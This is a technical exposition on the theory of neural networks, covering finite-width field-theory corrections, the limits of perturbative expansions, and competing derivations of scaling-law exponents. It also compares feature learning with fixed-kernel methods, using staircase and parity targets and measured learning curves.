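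Halverson and colleagues tested the idea on three kinds of untrained network with one hidden layer. They measured the average product of the outputs at four inputs, which the kernel fully determines in a Gaussian theory. They fitted a single number, the coupling, to the deviation from the Gaussian value, then used it to predict the average product at six inputs and at sets of four inputs not used in the fit. Both predictions agreed with experiment, and the coupling alone was enough to correct the Gaussian theory very accurately. This was a real test, since the six-input prediction could have failed. However, they had to measure the coupling first, and they did not test trained networks.

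Later work calculates the coupling from the architecture. *Neural Network Field Theories* (2023) does so at order $1/n$ for two single-layer networks with different nonlinear functions. The two networks have the same kernel, so they are identical at infinite width and first differ in their interactions. In the network with cosine units, the interaction is non-local: it directly links outputs at widely separated inputs. Familiar theories of particles have local interactions, so the resemblance to physics is limited. Some newer work uses the correspondence in the opposite direction, to construct physical theories from networks. *What Neural Network Field Theory Can and Cannot Realise on a Computer* (2026) cites a construction of string theory.

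Grosvenor and Jefferson (2022), in *The edge of chaos*, derived a field theory directly from the equations of a random network, instead of fitting one, to find out whether finite width moves the critical point, as earlier experiments had suggested. They found corrections to the correlation length, the depth to which information about the input survives, but the critical point did not appear to move. They advise skepticism about this result because their expansion holds only for weak coupling and breaks down at the critical point.

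Guillen and colleagues provide separate support for the result. They found that the critical setting for infinite width also prevents exponential growth with depth in every term of the $1/n$ series, for both signals and gradients. The sum of the terms can still grow exponentially, as it does in the formula for $R$ above.

### Why a series cannot describe a new phase

The magnet from the first section shows what an expansion of this kind can and cannot do. Suppose each atom responds to an outside field $h$ and, with strength $J$, to the average magnetization $m$ of all the atoms. At temperature $T$, the magnetization satisfies

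$$m = \tanh\!\Bigl(\frac{Jm+h}{T}\Bigr).$$

If the atoms ignored each other, $J$ would be zero and a weak field would give $m \approx h/T$. Adding their influence on each other as a series gives

$$m \approx \frac{h}{T}\Bigl[1+\frac{J}{T}+\Bigl(\frac{J}{T}\Bigr)^2+\cdots\Bigr] = \frac{h}{T-J}.$$

When $J/T = 0.1$, the first correction brings the answer within 1 percent of the exact value. When $J/T = 0.9$, the corrected answer is 1.9 times the value for independent atoms, but the exact answer is 10 times that value. At $J/T = 1$ the series diverges.

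Beyond that point the iron magnetizes without any outside field. With $J/T = 1.5$ and $h = 0$, the equation has stable solutions at $m = 0.86$ and $m = -0.86$, but the series gives zero at every order because each of its terms is proportional to $h$. The growth of the terms can show roughly where the magnet changes phase, but they don't describe the magnetized state.

The $1/n$ expansion has the same weakness. It starts from units that all follow the same bell curve and slightly deforms that curve. When units specialize, some respond strongly to a feature while others don't, and their weights can fall into separate groups. A small quartic term makes the curve's tails fatter but doesn't split it into several peaks.

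How much this matters depends on whether networks learn through such transitions. Helias and colleagues describe cases in which they do, where specialization begins suddenly as the number of training examples increases. Huang and Deng are more cautious and say that whether the change from lazy to rich training is sharp depends on the model. Where the change is gradual, an expansion may describe its early stage.

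### Methods that do not expand

Even without a sharp transition, the series can fail if the training set is large enough. The Gaussian limit assumes that the width $n$ goes to infinity while the number of examples $P$ stays fixed. Helias and colleagues instead let both grow with $P/n$ held constant, and feature learning then survives in the limit. The ReLU network of width 500 has a depth-to-width ratio $r$ of only 0.01, but if it trains on 45,000 images, $P/n$ is 90. A small $r$ guarantees that the untrained network is close to Gaussian, but training on that much data may still change the network a lot. This fits the earlier finding by Lee, Xiao and colleagues that the linear approximation gets worse as the training set grows.

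The first correction also does not always capture how feature learning affects test error. Helias and colleagues cite an analysis of deep linear networks, trained on examples from a known rule, in which this effect appears only at second order or higher.

Their lecture notes therefore concentrate on non-perturbative methods, which solve for the kernel and the network's outputs together instead of correcting a fixed kernel step by step. In one version, training changes only the kernel's overall scale, while in another it can also change the kernel's shape to fit the target. The notes treat one training set at a time, and refer to a review by Zohar Ringel and others for field theories that also average over possible training sets. The non-perturbative methods lead to self-consistent equations similar to the one for the magnet. These equations can have several solutions, so they can describe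 a phase that no expansion around independent units would reach.

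## Can the statistics of the data predict how loss falls with scale?

Developers use scaling laws to plan training runs for large networks. Over many orders of magnitude, the loss falls roughly as a power of the number of training examples, and similarly with the number of parameters and the amount of computation. The power is called the scaling exponent. For a model with a fixed kernel, the exponent follows from the statistics of the data. Language models learn features as they train, so this result doesn't apply to them. But one theory published in 2026 predicts their exponents from two measured properties of text, while according to a rival account, the exponents are the same for almost any text.

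### From a spectrum to an exponent

List the kernel's eigenfunctions in order of eigenvalue, largest first, and call the $k$-th one mode $k$. Suppose the target's power in mode $k$, written $v_k^2$ earlier, falls as $k^{-b}$ with $b$ greater than 1. By the budget rule for kernel methods, $P$ examples can teach about $P$ modes, starting with those that have the largest eigenvalues. If the model learns the first $P$ modes perfectly and none of the others, the remaining error is

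$$E(P) \approx \sum_{k>P} k^{-b} \approx \int_P^\infty k^{-b}\,dk = \frac{P^{-(b-1)}}{b-1}.$$

With $b = 1.3$, the scaling exponent is $b - 1 = 0.3$. Doubling the data then cuts the error by 19 percent, halving the error takes about 10 times as much data, and a tenfold cut takes about 2,150 times as much. The exponent is only the amount by which $b$ exceeds 1, so a small mistake in $b$ greatly changes these figures. If $b$ were 1.1, halving the error would take 1,024 times as much data.

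The sharp cut at mode $P$ is an idealization, and it hides a limit on the rule. Let the eigenvalues fall as $k^{-a}$. The error formula of Simon, Dickens and colleagues then implies that a kernel method leaves about a fraction $(k/P)^a$ of each early mode unlearned. Together these leftovers contribute

$$P^{-2a}\sum_{k\le P} k^{\,2a-b}.$$

When $b$ is below $2a+1$, the modes near $P$ contribute most of this sum, and the total still falls as $P^{-(b-1)}$. Above that value, the first few modes contribute most, and the error falls as $P^{-2a}$ however smooth the target is. So the exponent is the smaller of $b-1$ and $2a$. With $a = 1.3$, the exponent can't exceed 2.6, which is far above the 0.3 of the example. The number of features usually limits a model first. A model can't learn more modes than it has features, so with a fixed number of features the error eventually levels off.

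### Four ways for loss to fall

*Explaining Neural Scaling Laws* (Bahri, Dyer and colleagues, 2021) placed the spectral argument within a scheme of four regimes, which differ in what keeps the loss from falling further and in whether the dataset or the network grows.

| What limits the loss | Adding examples | Enlarging the network |
|---|---|---|
| Variance | Exponent 1, when examples far outnumber parameters | Exponent 1 in the width, when the width far exceeds the number of examples |
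| Resolution | Exponent depends on the data, when parameters far outnumber examples | Exponent depends on the data, when examples far outnumber parameters |

In the variance-limited regimes, the loss is already near a limiting value, and the remaining gap comes from random error. The training loss is an average over $P$ examples, so its variance falls as $1/P$. The variance of the output of a wide network of width $n$ around its limit falls as $1/n$, as in the finite-width corrections. In both cases, a smooth loss approaches its limit with exponent 1, whatever the data or the architecture. Bahri and colleagues measured exponents close to 1 across several datasets, architectures and loss functions, but they needed extreme settings, with about 1,000 parameters in one case and about 100 examples in the other. They consider the resolution-limited regimes closer to practice.

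There, the network has to fill in the gaps between training examples. Suppose the inputs lie on a smooth surface whose dimension $d$ can be much smaller than the number of pixels in an image. The typical distance from a new input to the nearest training example falls as $P^{-1/d}$. Halving that distance takes $2^d$ times as many examples, or 1,024 times as many for $d = 10$. If the error grows smoothly with distance, the loss falls as $P^{-c/d}$, where $c$ is at least 2, and typically at least 4 for a model that approximates the target accurately with flat pieces.

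Kernels give the same dependence on dimension. On a $d$-dimensional surface, the eigenvalues of a $t$-times differentiable kernel fall at least as fast as $k^{-(1+t/d)}$, and Bahri and colleagues expect those of a generic kernel to fall no faster. If the target gives every feature the same typical weight, the target's power falls at the same rate as the eigenvalues, so $b = 1 + t/d$ and the loss exponent is $t/d$. In this linear setting, the loss falls with the same exponent whether one adds parameters or examples.

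The prediction was accurate when the researchers controlled the dimension. One deep network, the teacher, labelled data for another, the student, and the measured exponents closely matched $4/d$. The relationship was less clear on standard image datasets. Merging the 100 classes of one dataset into broader categories left the exponent unchanged, but adding noise to the images of another changed it a lot. For these networks, the exponent depends more on the inputs than on the classification task.

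### Random features, layers and training time

Maloney, Roberts and Sully (2022), in *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out how data and parameters limit the loss together. Their target was an empirical formula for language models with $N$ parameters and $P$ training tokens, the words or pieces of words that such a model reads:

$$L(N,P) = \left[\left(\frac{N_c}{N}\right)^{\alpha_N/\alpha_P} + \frac{P_c}{P}\right]^{\alpha_P}.$$

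The loss falls with the amount of data $P$ as $P^{-\alpha_P}$ when parameters are unlimited, and with the number of parameters $N$ as $N^{-\alpha_N}$ when data is unlimited. If only one of the two grows, the loss levels off at a value determined by the other.

The solvable model reproduces this behavior. Its inputs are generated from latent variables, which are hidden quantities with a power-law spectrum. A random linear rule generates the labels. The student computes $N$ random features of each input and fits only the weights on those features. *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* (2024), which solves a model of the same kind, compares this student to a two-layer network with a random first layer and linear units. Maloney and colleagues averaged the loss over random draws of the data and the features, using diagrams from physics that simplify when $N$ and $P$ are both large.

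Inputs with independent, identically distributed components gave no scaling law. Plain regression on power-law inputs didn't behave correctly either, because the spectrum ends at the number of input dimensions. Nonlinear features extend the spectrum's power law to more modes, and the researchers think this is an important part of what a real network contributes. But once the examples or the features outnumber the latent variables, the model's loss stops following a power law. No language-model experiment had shown this by 2022. Nobody knows how many latent variables real text has, so the model can't predict where its scaling law should stop.

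The argument also requires the network's layers to preserve the data's power-law spectrum. Paquette, Xiao and Zhu (2026) proved in *Power-Law Spectrum of the Random Feature Model* that a random layer with a polynomial nonlinearity preserves the spectral exponent of Gaussian data, apart from logarithmic factors. Those factors matter at realistic sizes. For data with a spectral exponent of 1.31, a random ReLU or tanh layer flattened the fitted slope by up to 0.26. If the target's power followed the flattened slope, the scaling exponent would drop from 0.31 to 0.05. An asymptotic theorem is therefore of limited help for estimating $b$ from a few hundred measured eigenvalues.

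Kramp, Lindner and Helias (2026), in *Dynamics of neural scaling laws in random feature regression*, added training time. They used dynamical mean-field theory, which follows a few collective quantities through training in place of the individual weights. In their setup the loss is a sum over examples, the target gives every feature a similar weight, and mode $k$ is learned at a rate of roughly $P\lambda_k$. With $\lambda_k \propto k^{-b}$, training for a time $t$ reaches modes up to about $(Pt)^{1/b}$. The error in the remaining modes is

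$$E(t) \propto (Pt)^{-(b-1)/b}.$$

For $b = 1.3$ this gives an exponent of 0.23. The true decay is somewhat slower because the modes interact through the shared training set, and the modes that are learned slowly also slow the learning of the others. In finite systems, a correction from the number of features also makes the curve deviate from a pure power law.

If the training steps are noisy, the error falls to a minimum and then rises as noise accumulates in the weights. The best time to stop training is inversely proportional to the strength of the noise and doesn't depend on the number of examples or features. Kramp and colleagues found that the test loss is self-averaging over draws of the training set. Simulations supported the main results, but the theory covers only linearized models.

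A power-law spectrum also affects how the error falls when the hidden weights learn. *Analyzing Neural Scaling Laws in Two-Layer Networks with Power-Law Data Spectra* (Worschech and Rosenow, 2024) studies a student network whose hidden units come to imitate particular units of a teacher network. When all directions of the input have equal variance, the error falls exponentially once the units have specialized. With a power-law spectrum, it falls as a power law instead. The example is small and its teacher is artificial, but it shows that slow, power-law improvement doesn't require fixed features.

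### Exponents from the statistics of text

A language model's loss is the average negative logarithm of the probability it gives to the actual next token. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026) propose in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language* that more data lowers this loss mainly by letting the model use longer contexts. Their derivation requires two statistics of the text.

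The first is the conditional entropy $H_s$, the uncertainty about the next token that remains when one knows the $s$ tokens before it. It falls towards a floor $H_\infty$ as the context grows:

$$H_s - H_\infty \propto s^{-\gamma}.$$

The second is the correlation between tokens $s$ places apart. A table $C(s)$ records, for every pair of tokens, how much more or less often they occur at that distance than they would by chance. The table's largest singular value measures the strongest signal in it:

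$$\lVert C(s)\rVert \propto s^{-\beta}.$$

The scaling exponent then follows in a few steps.

1. A sample of $P$ tokens gives each entry of the table with a random error of about $P^{-1/2}$, by the same square-root rule that applies to the insurer's claims.
2. The correlation at distance $s$ stands out from this error only if $s^{-\beta}$ is larger than $P^{-1/2}$. The longest useful context is therefore $s^* \propto P^{1/(2\beta)}$.
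3. A model that makes full use of that context has a loss of about $H_{s^*}$, so its excess over the floor falls as $(s^*)^{-\gamma}$.

Substituting the second step into the third gives

$$L(P) - H_\infty \propto P^{-\gamma/(2\beta)}.$$

Cagnetta and colleagues measured both statistics on TinyStories, a collection of short stories written by language models, and on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles.

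| Corpus | $\gamma$ | $\beta$ | Predicted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.185 ± 0.013 |
| WikiText | 0.265 ± 0.016 | 0.94 ± 0.16 | 0.141 ± 0.025 |

On TinyStories, ten times as much text should make the useful context 3.7 times as long and reduce the excess loss by 35 percent. On WikiText, it should reduce the excess loss by 28 percent.

The researchers then trained transformers, the standard architecture for language models, from scratch on different amounts of text. The loss curves followed the predicted slopes. The confidence intervals of the fitted exponents overlapped with the predictions for all 8 points on WikiText and for up to 10 of the first 12 on TinyStories.

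A more demanding test used the loss at each context length separately. The curves of loss against $P$ look quite different for different context lengths, but the theory implies that plotting $s^{\gamma}L_s$ against $P/s^{2\beta}$ makes them a single curve. This held to a good approximation on both corpora. One exception was a LLaMA-style model on TinyStories, whose curves lined up better with a $\beta$ of 0.6 to 0.7 than with the measured 0.88.

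The third step of the derivation makes the strong assumption that the model learns the patterns within its useful context so quickly that its errors there soon stop mattering. Cagnetta and colleagues expect fixed kernels, shallow networks and models that only count short word sequences to violate this assumption. These methods need too many examples because the number of possible contexts grows exponentially with context length. The transformers met the assumption in a direct check on contexts of up to 12 tokens, where their remaining errors fell faster than the predicted scaling law.

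The theory thus relies on the network having learned much of the structure of language, but does not explain how the network learns it. Its first step averages over text, so the theory's success is no evidence that the network's units resemble a gas.

One of those statistics, $\gamma$, had to be estimated from trained neural networks. Counting can't measure $H_s$, because most long contexts never occur twice, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated $\gamma$ from how the loss of the model trained on the most data falls as its context grows. The test isn't circular, because they took $\gamma$ from the effect of context length and used it to predict the effect of the amount of data. Several architectures also gave consistent values of $\gamma$. However, making the forecast requires a well-trained model first.

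The experiments also covered a modest range, with useful context reaching only a few tens of tokens, while the largest models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of 100,000 or more. On WikiText, the correlations follow one power law up to a distance of about 32 tokens and a different one beyond it. The prediction uses the first, so a much larger run might show a different exponent.

### Exponents that don't depend on the data

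Liu and Gore (2026), in *Neural Scaling Universality*, argue that the exponents have nothing to do with power laws in text. For large, well-trained language models they propose

$$L = \frac{c_\tau}{\tau^{1/3}} + \frac{c_w}{n} + \frac{c_\ell}{\ell} + L_0,$$

where $\tau$ is training time weighted by step size, $n$ is the width, $\ell$ is the number of layers and $L_0$ is the floor. Data and architecture change the coefficients but leave the exponents alone.

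The time term comes from the softmax, the function that turns a network's scores into probabilities. As the right predictions become nearly certain, its gradients shrink, and the loss falls only as the inverse cube root of training time. The width term comes from superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, so the features interfere with each other. For the depth term, Liu and Gore argue that many layers of a trained network do similar work and average out each other's errors, which is the kind of averaging Weaver described.

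If a model sees each token once, training time grows roughly in proportion to the amount of data, so the data exponent should also be one third. Measurements on language models roughly agree. Liu and Gore fitted the time exponent as a free parameter for four models in the public Pythia family and got values from 0.31 to 0.37. Two published fits for the Chinchilla models give data exponents of 0.28 and 0.37. The Pythia models cover too small a range of sizes to test the width and depth terms as firmly, and Liu and Gore present the scheme as a hypothesis.

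Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026), in *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, support only part of this. They trained small transformers to predict random walks on a random network of about 8,000 points and 50,000 links, data that contain no power laws. The loss still followed a power law in the amount of data, with an exponent of about 0.75. *Neural Scaling Laws From Large-N Field Theory* calls power-law data necessary for scaling laws, but this experiment contradicts that claim for nonlinear models.

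But the exponent for model size in these experiments varied with the training text. It was 0.98 on text generated from word-pair frequencies, 0.55 on text from one-layer transformers, and 0.50 on text from two-layer transformers. The data exponent was steadier, at roughly 0.5 on natural language and the datasets derived from it, which is above both one third and the values that Cagnetta and colleagues predict.

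Some of the disagreement may come from curve fitting. Barkeshli and colleagues show that leaving out the loss floor can understate an exponent by more than a factor of two, and Cagnetta and colleagues rescale the raw loss to line up their curves without subtracting a floor. The experiments also differ in how they limit data. Cagnetta and colleagues limited the amount of text and made sure that model size and computation were not the bottleneck, while Liu and Gore describe training on a stream of new text, where the number of steps and the amount of data grow together. Liu and Gore also suggest that the two accounts could be reconciled if the statistics of the data set the exponent early in training and the softmax sets it once predictions become sharp.

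A linear model with $b = 1.5$ also improves with training time to the power of one third, so another measured exponent near one third wouldn't settle the question. A better experiment would train one architecture on artificial languages with adjustable $\gamma$ and $\beta$. If the statistics of the data determine the exponent, a language with $\gamma = 0.3$ and $\beta = 0.9$ should give 0.17, and one with $\gamma = \beta = 0.6$ should give 0.5. Liu and Gore's account predicts about 0.33 for both, with different coefficients. Training would have to continue until the model's predictions were sharp, and the fits would have to include a floor. The experiment should also vary the number of distinct tokens while keeping the number of training steps fixed. If the number of steps matters rather than the number of distinct tokens, repeating old text should work nearly as well as adding new text,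 provided that the original sample is large and varied enough.

### The change of trend in 2026

In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's losses from pretraining, the long first stage in which a language model learns to predict text. His post, *Perplexity and Intelligence*, reports log-perplexity, which is the same average loss per token as above.

Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, analyzed the figures for METR, an organization that evaluates AI models. The data cover 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI. From 2022 to early 2026 the loss fell by about 0.022 a year. After a break in the trend in February 2026, it fell by about 0.156 a year, 7.1 times as fast. Extrapolating the earlier trend would have predicted that a fall of 0.156 would take about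 seven years.

The earlier line was already a rough summary. *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (overfeed.news, 2026) reports a loss of about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and 0.91 for GPT-4. That drop equals more than three years of progress at the slow rate. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, cites the new figures as evidence that pretraining is still improving.

Successive models differ in their data, size and training methods as well as in scale, so a plot of their loss against date isn't a scaling law. Still, a fixed scaling law limits the shape of such a plot. If computation grows by the same factor every year, the loss above the floor shrinks by the same fraction every year, so the yearly fall in loss gets smaller. To make the yearly fall seven times larger under the same law, the growth factor would have to be raised to at least the seventh power. A developer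 who had been doubling computation every year would have to multiply it by at least 128 instead. Such growth is hard to believe, so changes in methods or training data probably account for much of the acceleration. Since the test set is all code, a larger share of code in the training data could explain part of it.

Neither theory of exponents could have predicted this, even if its exponent were exactly right. An exponent describes how fast loss falls with more data or computation when the method stays the same, but a better method can lower the coefficient instead. Halving the coefficient halves the loss above the floor at every scale. Achieving the same reduction with more data alone would take 8 times as much data if the exponent were one third, and about 42 times as much with the 0.185 predicted for TinyStories.

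## What do fixed-kernel theories miss when a network learns features?

Unlike a fixed kernel, a network that learns features can change which patterns it learns easily as it trains. For some targets, this reduces the number of training examples needed from roughly the cube of the number of input variables to a multiple of that number. For others, it helps much less. On image tasks, it makes the error fall faster as the training set grows.

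### Three relevant inputs out of a hundred

Let each example consist of $d = 100$ random signs, $+1$ or $-1$, and let the target depend on only three of them:

$$f(x) = x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3.$$

The learner is not told which three inputs matter. Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2022), in *The merged-staircase property*, call such a function a staircase because each term adds one new input to the previous term.

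The limiting kernel of a fully connected network depends only on the lengths of two inputs and the angle between them. Swapping coordinates 3 and 57 in every input leaves the kernel unchanged, so $x_1x_2x_3$ and $x_1x_2x_{57}$ have the same eigenvalue, as do all 161,700 products of three different coordinates. By the budget rule for kernels, $P$ examples give each of these products a learnability of at most $P/161{,}700$. A learnability of one half therefore requires at least 80,850 examples, and still leaves a quarter of the squared error in the last term. In dimension $d$ there are about $d^3/6$ such products, so the number of examples needed grows as $d^3$.

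Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2020), in *When Do Neural Networks Outperform Kernel Methods?*, proved a similar result for inputs spread evenly over a sphere. With many more than $d^2$ examples but far fewer than $d^3$, kernel regression learns the parts of a target up to degree two and essentially none of the higher-degree parts. It would learn the first two terms of the staircase but not the third.

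A less symmetric kernel doesn't solve the problem. Abbe and colleagues proved that any method that fits a weighted sum of fixed features needs on the order of $d^3$ examples, averaged over all possible choices of the three inputs. Someone has to choose the features before knowing which inputs matter, and no choice can favor most of the 161,700 triples at once.

Gradient descent can find the three inputs one after another. Consider a hidden unit with outgoing weight $a$ and incoming weights that start near zero. While the network's output is still small, each $w_i$ moves in proportion to the average of $a\,f(x)\,\phi'(w\cdot x)\,x_i$. Expanding $\phi'$ around zero gives, to leading order,

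$$\frac{dw_1}{dt} \propto a\,\phi'(0), \qquad \frac{dw_2}{dt} \propto a\,\phi''(0)\,w_1, \qquad \frac{dw_3}{dt} \propto a\,\phi'''(0)\,w_1w_2.$$

1. The input $x_1$ correlates with the target by itself, so $w_1$ grows immediately, in proportion to $t$.
2. The input $x_2$ has no correlation with the target by itself. But once $w_1$ has moved, the term $x_1x_2$ pushes $w_2$, which grows as $t^2$.
3. The weight $w_3$ needs both of the others and grows as $t^4$.

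The remaining 97 weights receive only random updates. A gradient estimated from $P$ examples has a random error of about $1/\sqrt{P}$ per input, or $\sqrt{d/P}$ over all the inputs. This total error is small once $P$ is well above $d$. Abbe and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer in the mean-field scaling can learn from a number of examples proportional to $d$. In their simulation with 100 inputs, 100 hidden units and a four-step staircase, the network learned the terms in order of degree.

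The theorem describes growth with dimension but gives no useful bound for 100 inputs. For a staircase with $k$ steps, the bound contains a factor of $e^{e^k}$, which is about 500 million for three steps.

### Targets without a staircase

If the target is $x_1x_2x_3$ alone, a parity of three inputs, each weight can grow only if the other two are already nonzero. If all three start at zero, they never move. Random initial weights of typical size $1/\sqrt{d} = 0.1$ give each weight an initial gradient of about $0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.01$, compared with 1 for the first step of the staircase.

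Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz (2023), in *SGD learning on neural networks*, estimate that gradient descent with a new example at each step needs about $d^{k-1}$ steps to learn a product of $k$ inputs out of $d$, for $k$ of at least two. A kernel needs about $d^k$ examples. For three inputs out of 100, that is roughly 10,000 examples for the network and a million for the kernel, ignoring constants. This saving of a factor of $d$ helps little with long products, since the network would still need about $10^{18}$ examples for ten inputs out of 100. The network has no such advantage in computation, because each step takes an amount proportional to $d$.

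For a target with several terms, they order the terms so that the largest number of new inputs in any one term is as small as possible, and call that number the leap. The staircase has leap 1 and the pure product of three has leap 3. Their general rule, with the leap in place of $k$, is a conjecture. They proved a version for certain polynomials of Gaussian inputs, with a modified training procedure. They also trained a network on a target whose four terms involve 1, 5, 9 and 14 of 100 inputs. The loss plateaued until the network began to learn the next group of inputs, then dropped. Reusing examples might reduce the number needed to about $d^{k/2}$, but this too is a conjecture.

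The leap captures something that a kernel's spectrum leaves out. Compare the staircase with

$$g(x) = x_1 + x_2x_3 + x_4x_5x_6.$$

Both functions have one term of each degree, with the same coefficients, so a kernel that treats all inputs alike has the same expected learning curve for both. By the leap rule, gradient descent needs on the order of $d$ steps for the staircase and $d^2$ for $g$, because the terms of $g$ share no inputs and learning one doesn't help with the next. Like Weaver's mirror-image molecules, the two functions differ in how their parts connect, which the statistics used by the kernel theory don't capture.

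### When kernels keep up

These examples are unfavorable to kernels because all 100 inputs vary equally. In photographs, most of the variation is in broad patches of light and dark, and the label depends mainly on the same patches. Ghorbani and colleagues modelled this by letting the target depend on $d_0$ directions in which the inputs have $r^2$ times as much variance as in the others. The dimension that matters for a kernel is then

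$$d_{\text{eff}} = \max\bigl(d_0,\; d/r^2\bigr).$$

Suppose the target depends on only 16 of 1,024 input directions. If all directions vary equally, a kernel method takes on the order of $1{,}024^3$ examples, about a billion, to learn a target of degree three. If the relevant directions have 64 times the variance of the rest, $d_{\text{eff}}$ is 16 and the number of examples falls to about $16^3$, or roughly 4,000. The kernel then does as well as if the irrelevant directions had been removed beforehand.

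The researchers tested this idea on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 60,000 small pictures of clothing. On the original pictures, kernels and a network with one hidden layer had similar accuracy. When they added fine-grained noise to the training and test images, which made the directions more equal, the kernels lost accuracy much faster than the network. On CIFAR-10, they replaced the broad patterns in the photographs with noise, leaving the fine detail, and a convolutional network again lost less accuracy than its kernel.

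So when a network performs only as well as a kernel, as Lee, Bahri and colleagues found on MNIST, it may still have learned features. The data may have made feature learning unnecessary.

### Comparing how fast the error falls

A kernel and a network can also have similar accuracy at one dataset size but improve at different rates with more data. Vyas, Bansal and Nakkiran (2022) therefore compared whole learning curves in *Limitations of the NTK for Understanding Generalization in Deep Learning*. They trained a convolutional network on up to 64,000 realistic computer-generated images to distinguish dogs from horses, and compared it with two fixed kernels. The empirical kernel came from the gradients of the same finite network at initialization, and the infinite-width kernel came from the infinite-width limit of its architecture. All three models used the same optimizer settings and a scaling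 under which they become identical at infinite width. The researchers repeated the comparison on the task of telling odd digits from even ones in photographs of house numbers.

| Model | Exponent, dogs and horses | Exponent, house numbers | Data needed to halve the error, dogs and horses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empirical kernel | 0.185 | 0.19 | 42 times as much |
| Infinite-width kernel | 0.213 | 0.22 | 26 times as much |
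| Network | 0.307 | 0.28 | 10 times as much |

The last column follows from the exponents if the error keeps falling as a power law and never levels off. The network's actual error on dogs and horses fell from 15 percent with 500 examples to 4.1 percent with 64,000.

The network in the table had a width of 64. Widths of 16 and 1,024 gave exponents of about 0.28, still well above those of the kernels. But with the training set fixed at 4,000 images, widening the network first reduced its error and then raised it towards that of the infinite-width kernel, so the kernel theory became more accurate as the network got worse. The rise was clearer on the house numbers, where Vyas and colleagues used 1,000 images and widths up to 4,096.

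Training step size matters too. With steps a thousand times smaller, the network's exponent fell to 0.204, slightly below that of the infinite-width kernel. Kernel theory usually assumes very small steps, so large steps may account for part of what it misses here. On a small artificial task, the network still beat both kernels when the steps were so small that shrinking them further made no difference.

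Vyas and colleagues also added the second-order term of the Taylor expansion around the initial weights. This lets the kernel change during training but keeps the second derivatives fixed, and the resulting model did not reproduce the network's learning curve. The experiment left out the third derivatives, so it doesn't fully test the finite-width theory. But the training sets were also up to a thousand times larger than the width, and such expansions assume that the width is larger than the training set.

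Researchers have since looked for the width at which feature learning fades. In *Beyond Scaling Curves*, Nikolaou, Krippendorf and colleagues (2025) measured how much training enlarges the neural tangent kernel relative to its initial size. In small fully connected networks with a standard initialization, the relative change began to shrink at a width of about 500 on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST and about 1,000 on CIFAR-10. Some layers of large language models are more than ten times as wide. But the experiments used little data and much simpler architectures, and Nikolaou and colleagues warn that the thresholds don't transfer directly. The threshold also depends on how the output is scaled, since networks in the mean-field scaling learn features at any width.

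They also found that the loss fell with an exponent of about 0.5 whether they enlarged the network or the dataset. But enlarging the network increased the number of directions that contributed substantially to the kernel, while adding data reduced it. We can therefore infer little from a scaling exponent about how training has changed the network internally.

### How feature learning changes the exponent

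Bordelon, Atanasov and Pehlevan (2024), in *How Feature Learning Can Improve Neural Scaling Laws*, worked out when learning features should improve a scaling law. Their model is a two-layer linear network acting on the eigenfunctions of the initial kernel. Let the eigenvalues fall as $k^{-a}$ and the target's power as $k^{-b}$, as before, and define

$$\delta = \frac{b-1}{a}.$$

A small $\delta$ means the target has a lot of power in modes that the initial kernel learns slowly. With a fixed kernel, training for time $t$ learns modes up to about $t^{1/a}$, so the loss falls as $t^{-\delta}$. If the features can change, the argument has three more steps.

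1. When $\delta$ is below 1, fitting the whole target with the initial features would take infinitely large weights. The weights keep growing as the network learns further modes, and the kernel grows with them. If the loss falls as $t^{-\chi}$, the kernel grows as $t^{1-\chi}$.
2. A larger kernel speeds up learning. Training for a time $t$ then achieves as much as a fixed kernel would in a time of about $t \times t^{1-\chi} = t^{2-\chi}$, so the loss falls as $t^{-\delta(2-\chi)}$.
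3. The two expressions for the loss have to agree, which requires $\chi = \delta(2-\chi)$, or

$$\chi = \frac{2\delta}{1+\delta}.$$

With $a = b = 1.3$, feature learning raises the exponent from the fixed kernel's 0.23 to 0.375, so halving the loss takes about 6 times as much training instead of 20 times. For the hardest targets, the exponent nearly doubles. When $\delta$ is above 1, finite weights are enough and the exponent stays the same, although the loss may still be lower by a constant factor. Bordelon and colleagues consider $\delta$ below 1 more typical of real data.

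The exponent for model size doesn't improve even on hard tasks, because the model can only recombine the features that a finite network starts with. This limits the gain when a developer divides a fixed amount of computation between a larger model and longer training. In the example with $a = b = 1.3$, the best exponent for computation rises only from 0.13 to 0.17.

These formulas held for nonlinear networks in several tests, though nothing guaranteed that they would. Four-layer networks trained on functions on a circle followed the predicted exponents for both hard and easy targets. So did networks trained on about a million generated handwritten digits. On CIFAR-5M, a large set of generated photographs, the loss followed the prediction at first but later fell faster, so the theory underestimates what these networks gain.

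The formula also nearly matches the result of Vyas and colleagues, though probably by coincidence. Setting $\delta = 0.185$ gives 0.312, compared with the measured 0.307. But Bordelon and colleagues derive exponents for squared error when each example is used once, while Vyas and colleagues measured classification error with repeated examples. The theory also starts from the infinite-width kernel, whose exponent of 0.213 would give 0.351.

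Bordelon and colleagues obtained their equations with dynamical mean-field theory, so a statistical theory can predict how much feature learning speeds up training. But the prediction depends on the target only through its power in each mode, which does not distinguish the staircase from $g$.

### What a kernel extracted after training can predict

Defenders of kernels can also compute the kernel from the trained network. Vyas and colleagues trained a network on a set of images, extracted its kernel and fitted a new model with that kernel to the same images. The new model's error was close to the network's at every dataset size, even when they fitted it to fresh images instead.

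Part of this agreement follows from how the kernel is defined. The kernel includes the derivatives of the output with respect to the outgoing weights, which are the activities of the last hidden layer. The sum of these activities, each multiplied by its trained outgoing weight, is the network's output. The kernel can therefore represent the function that the network learned.

Once frozen, such a kernel can't reproduce the part of the learning curve that comes from a network improving its kernel as it gets more data. Kernels extracted after training on 16,000 and 64,000 images gave exponents of 0.103 and 0.097, both lower than the initial kernel's 0.185. Training still improved the kernels despite these low exponents. With only 500 images for the final fit, the error kept falling as the number of images used to train the network rose from 500 to about a million.

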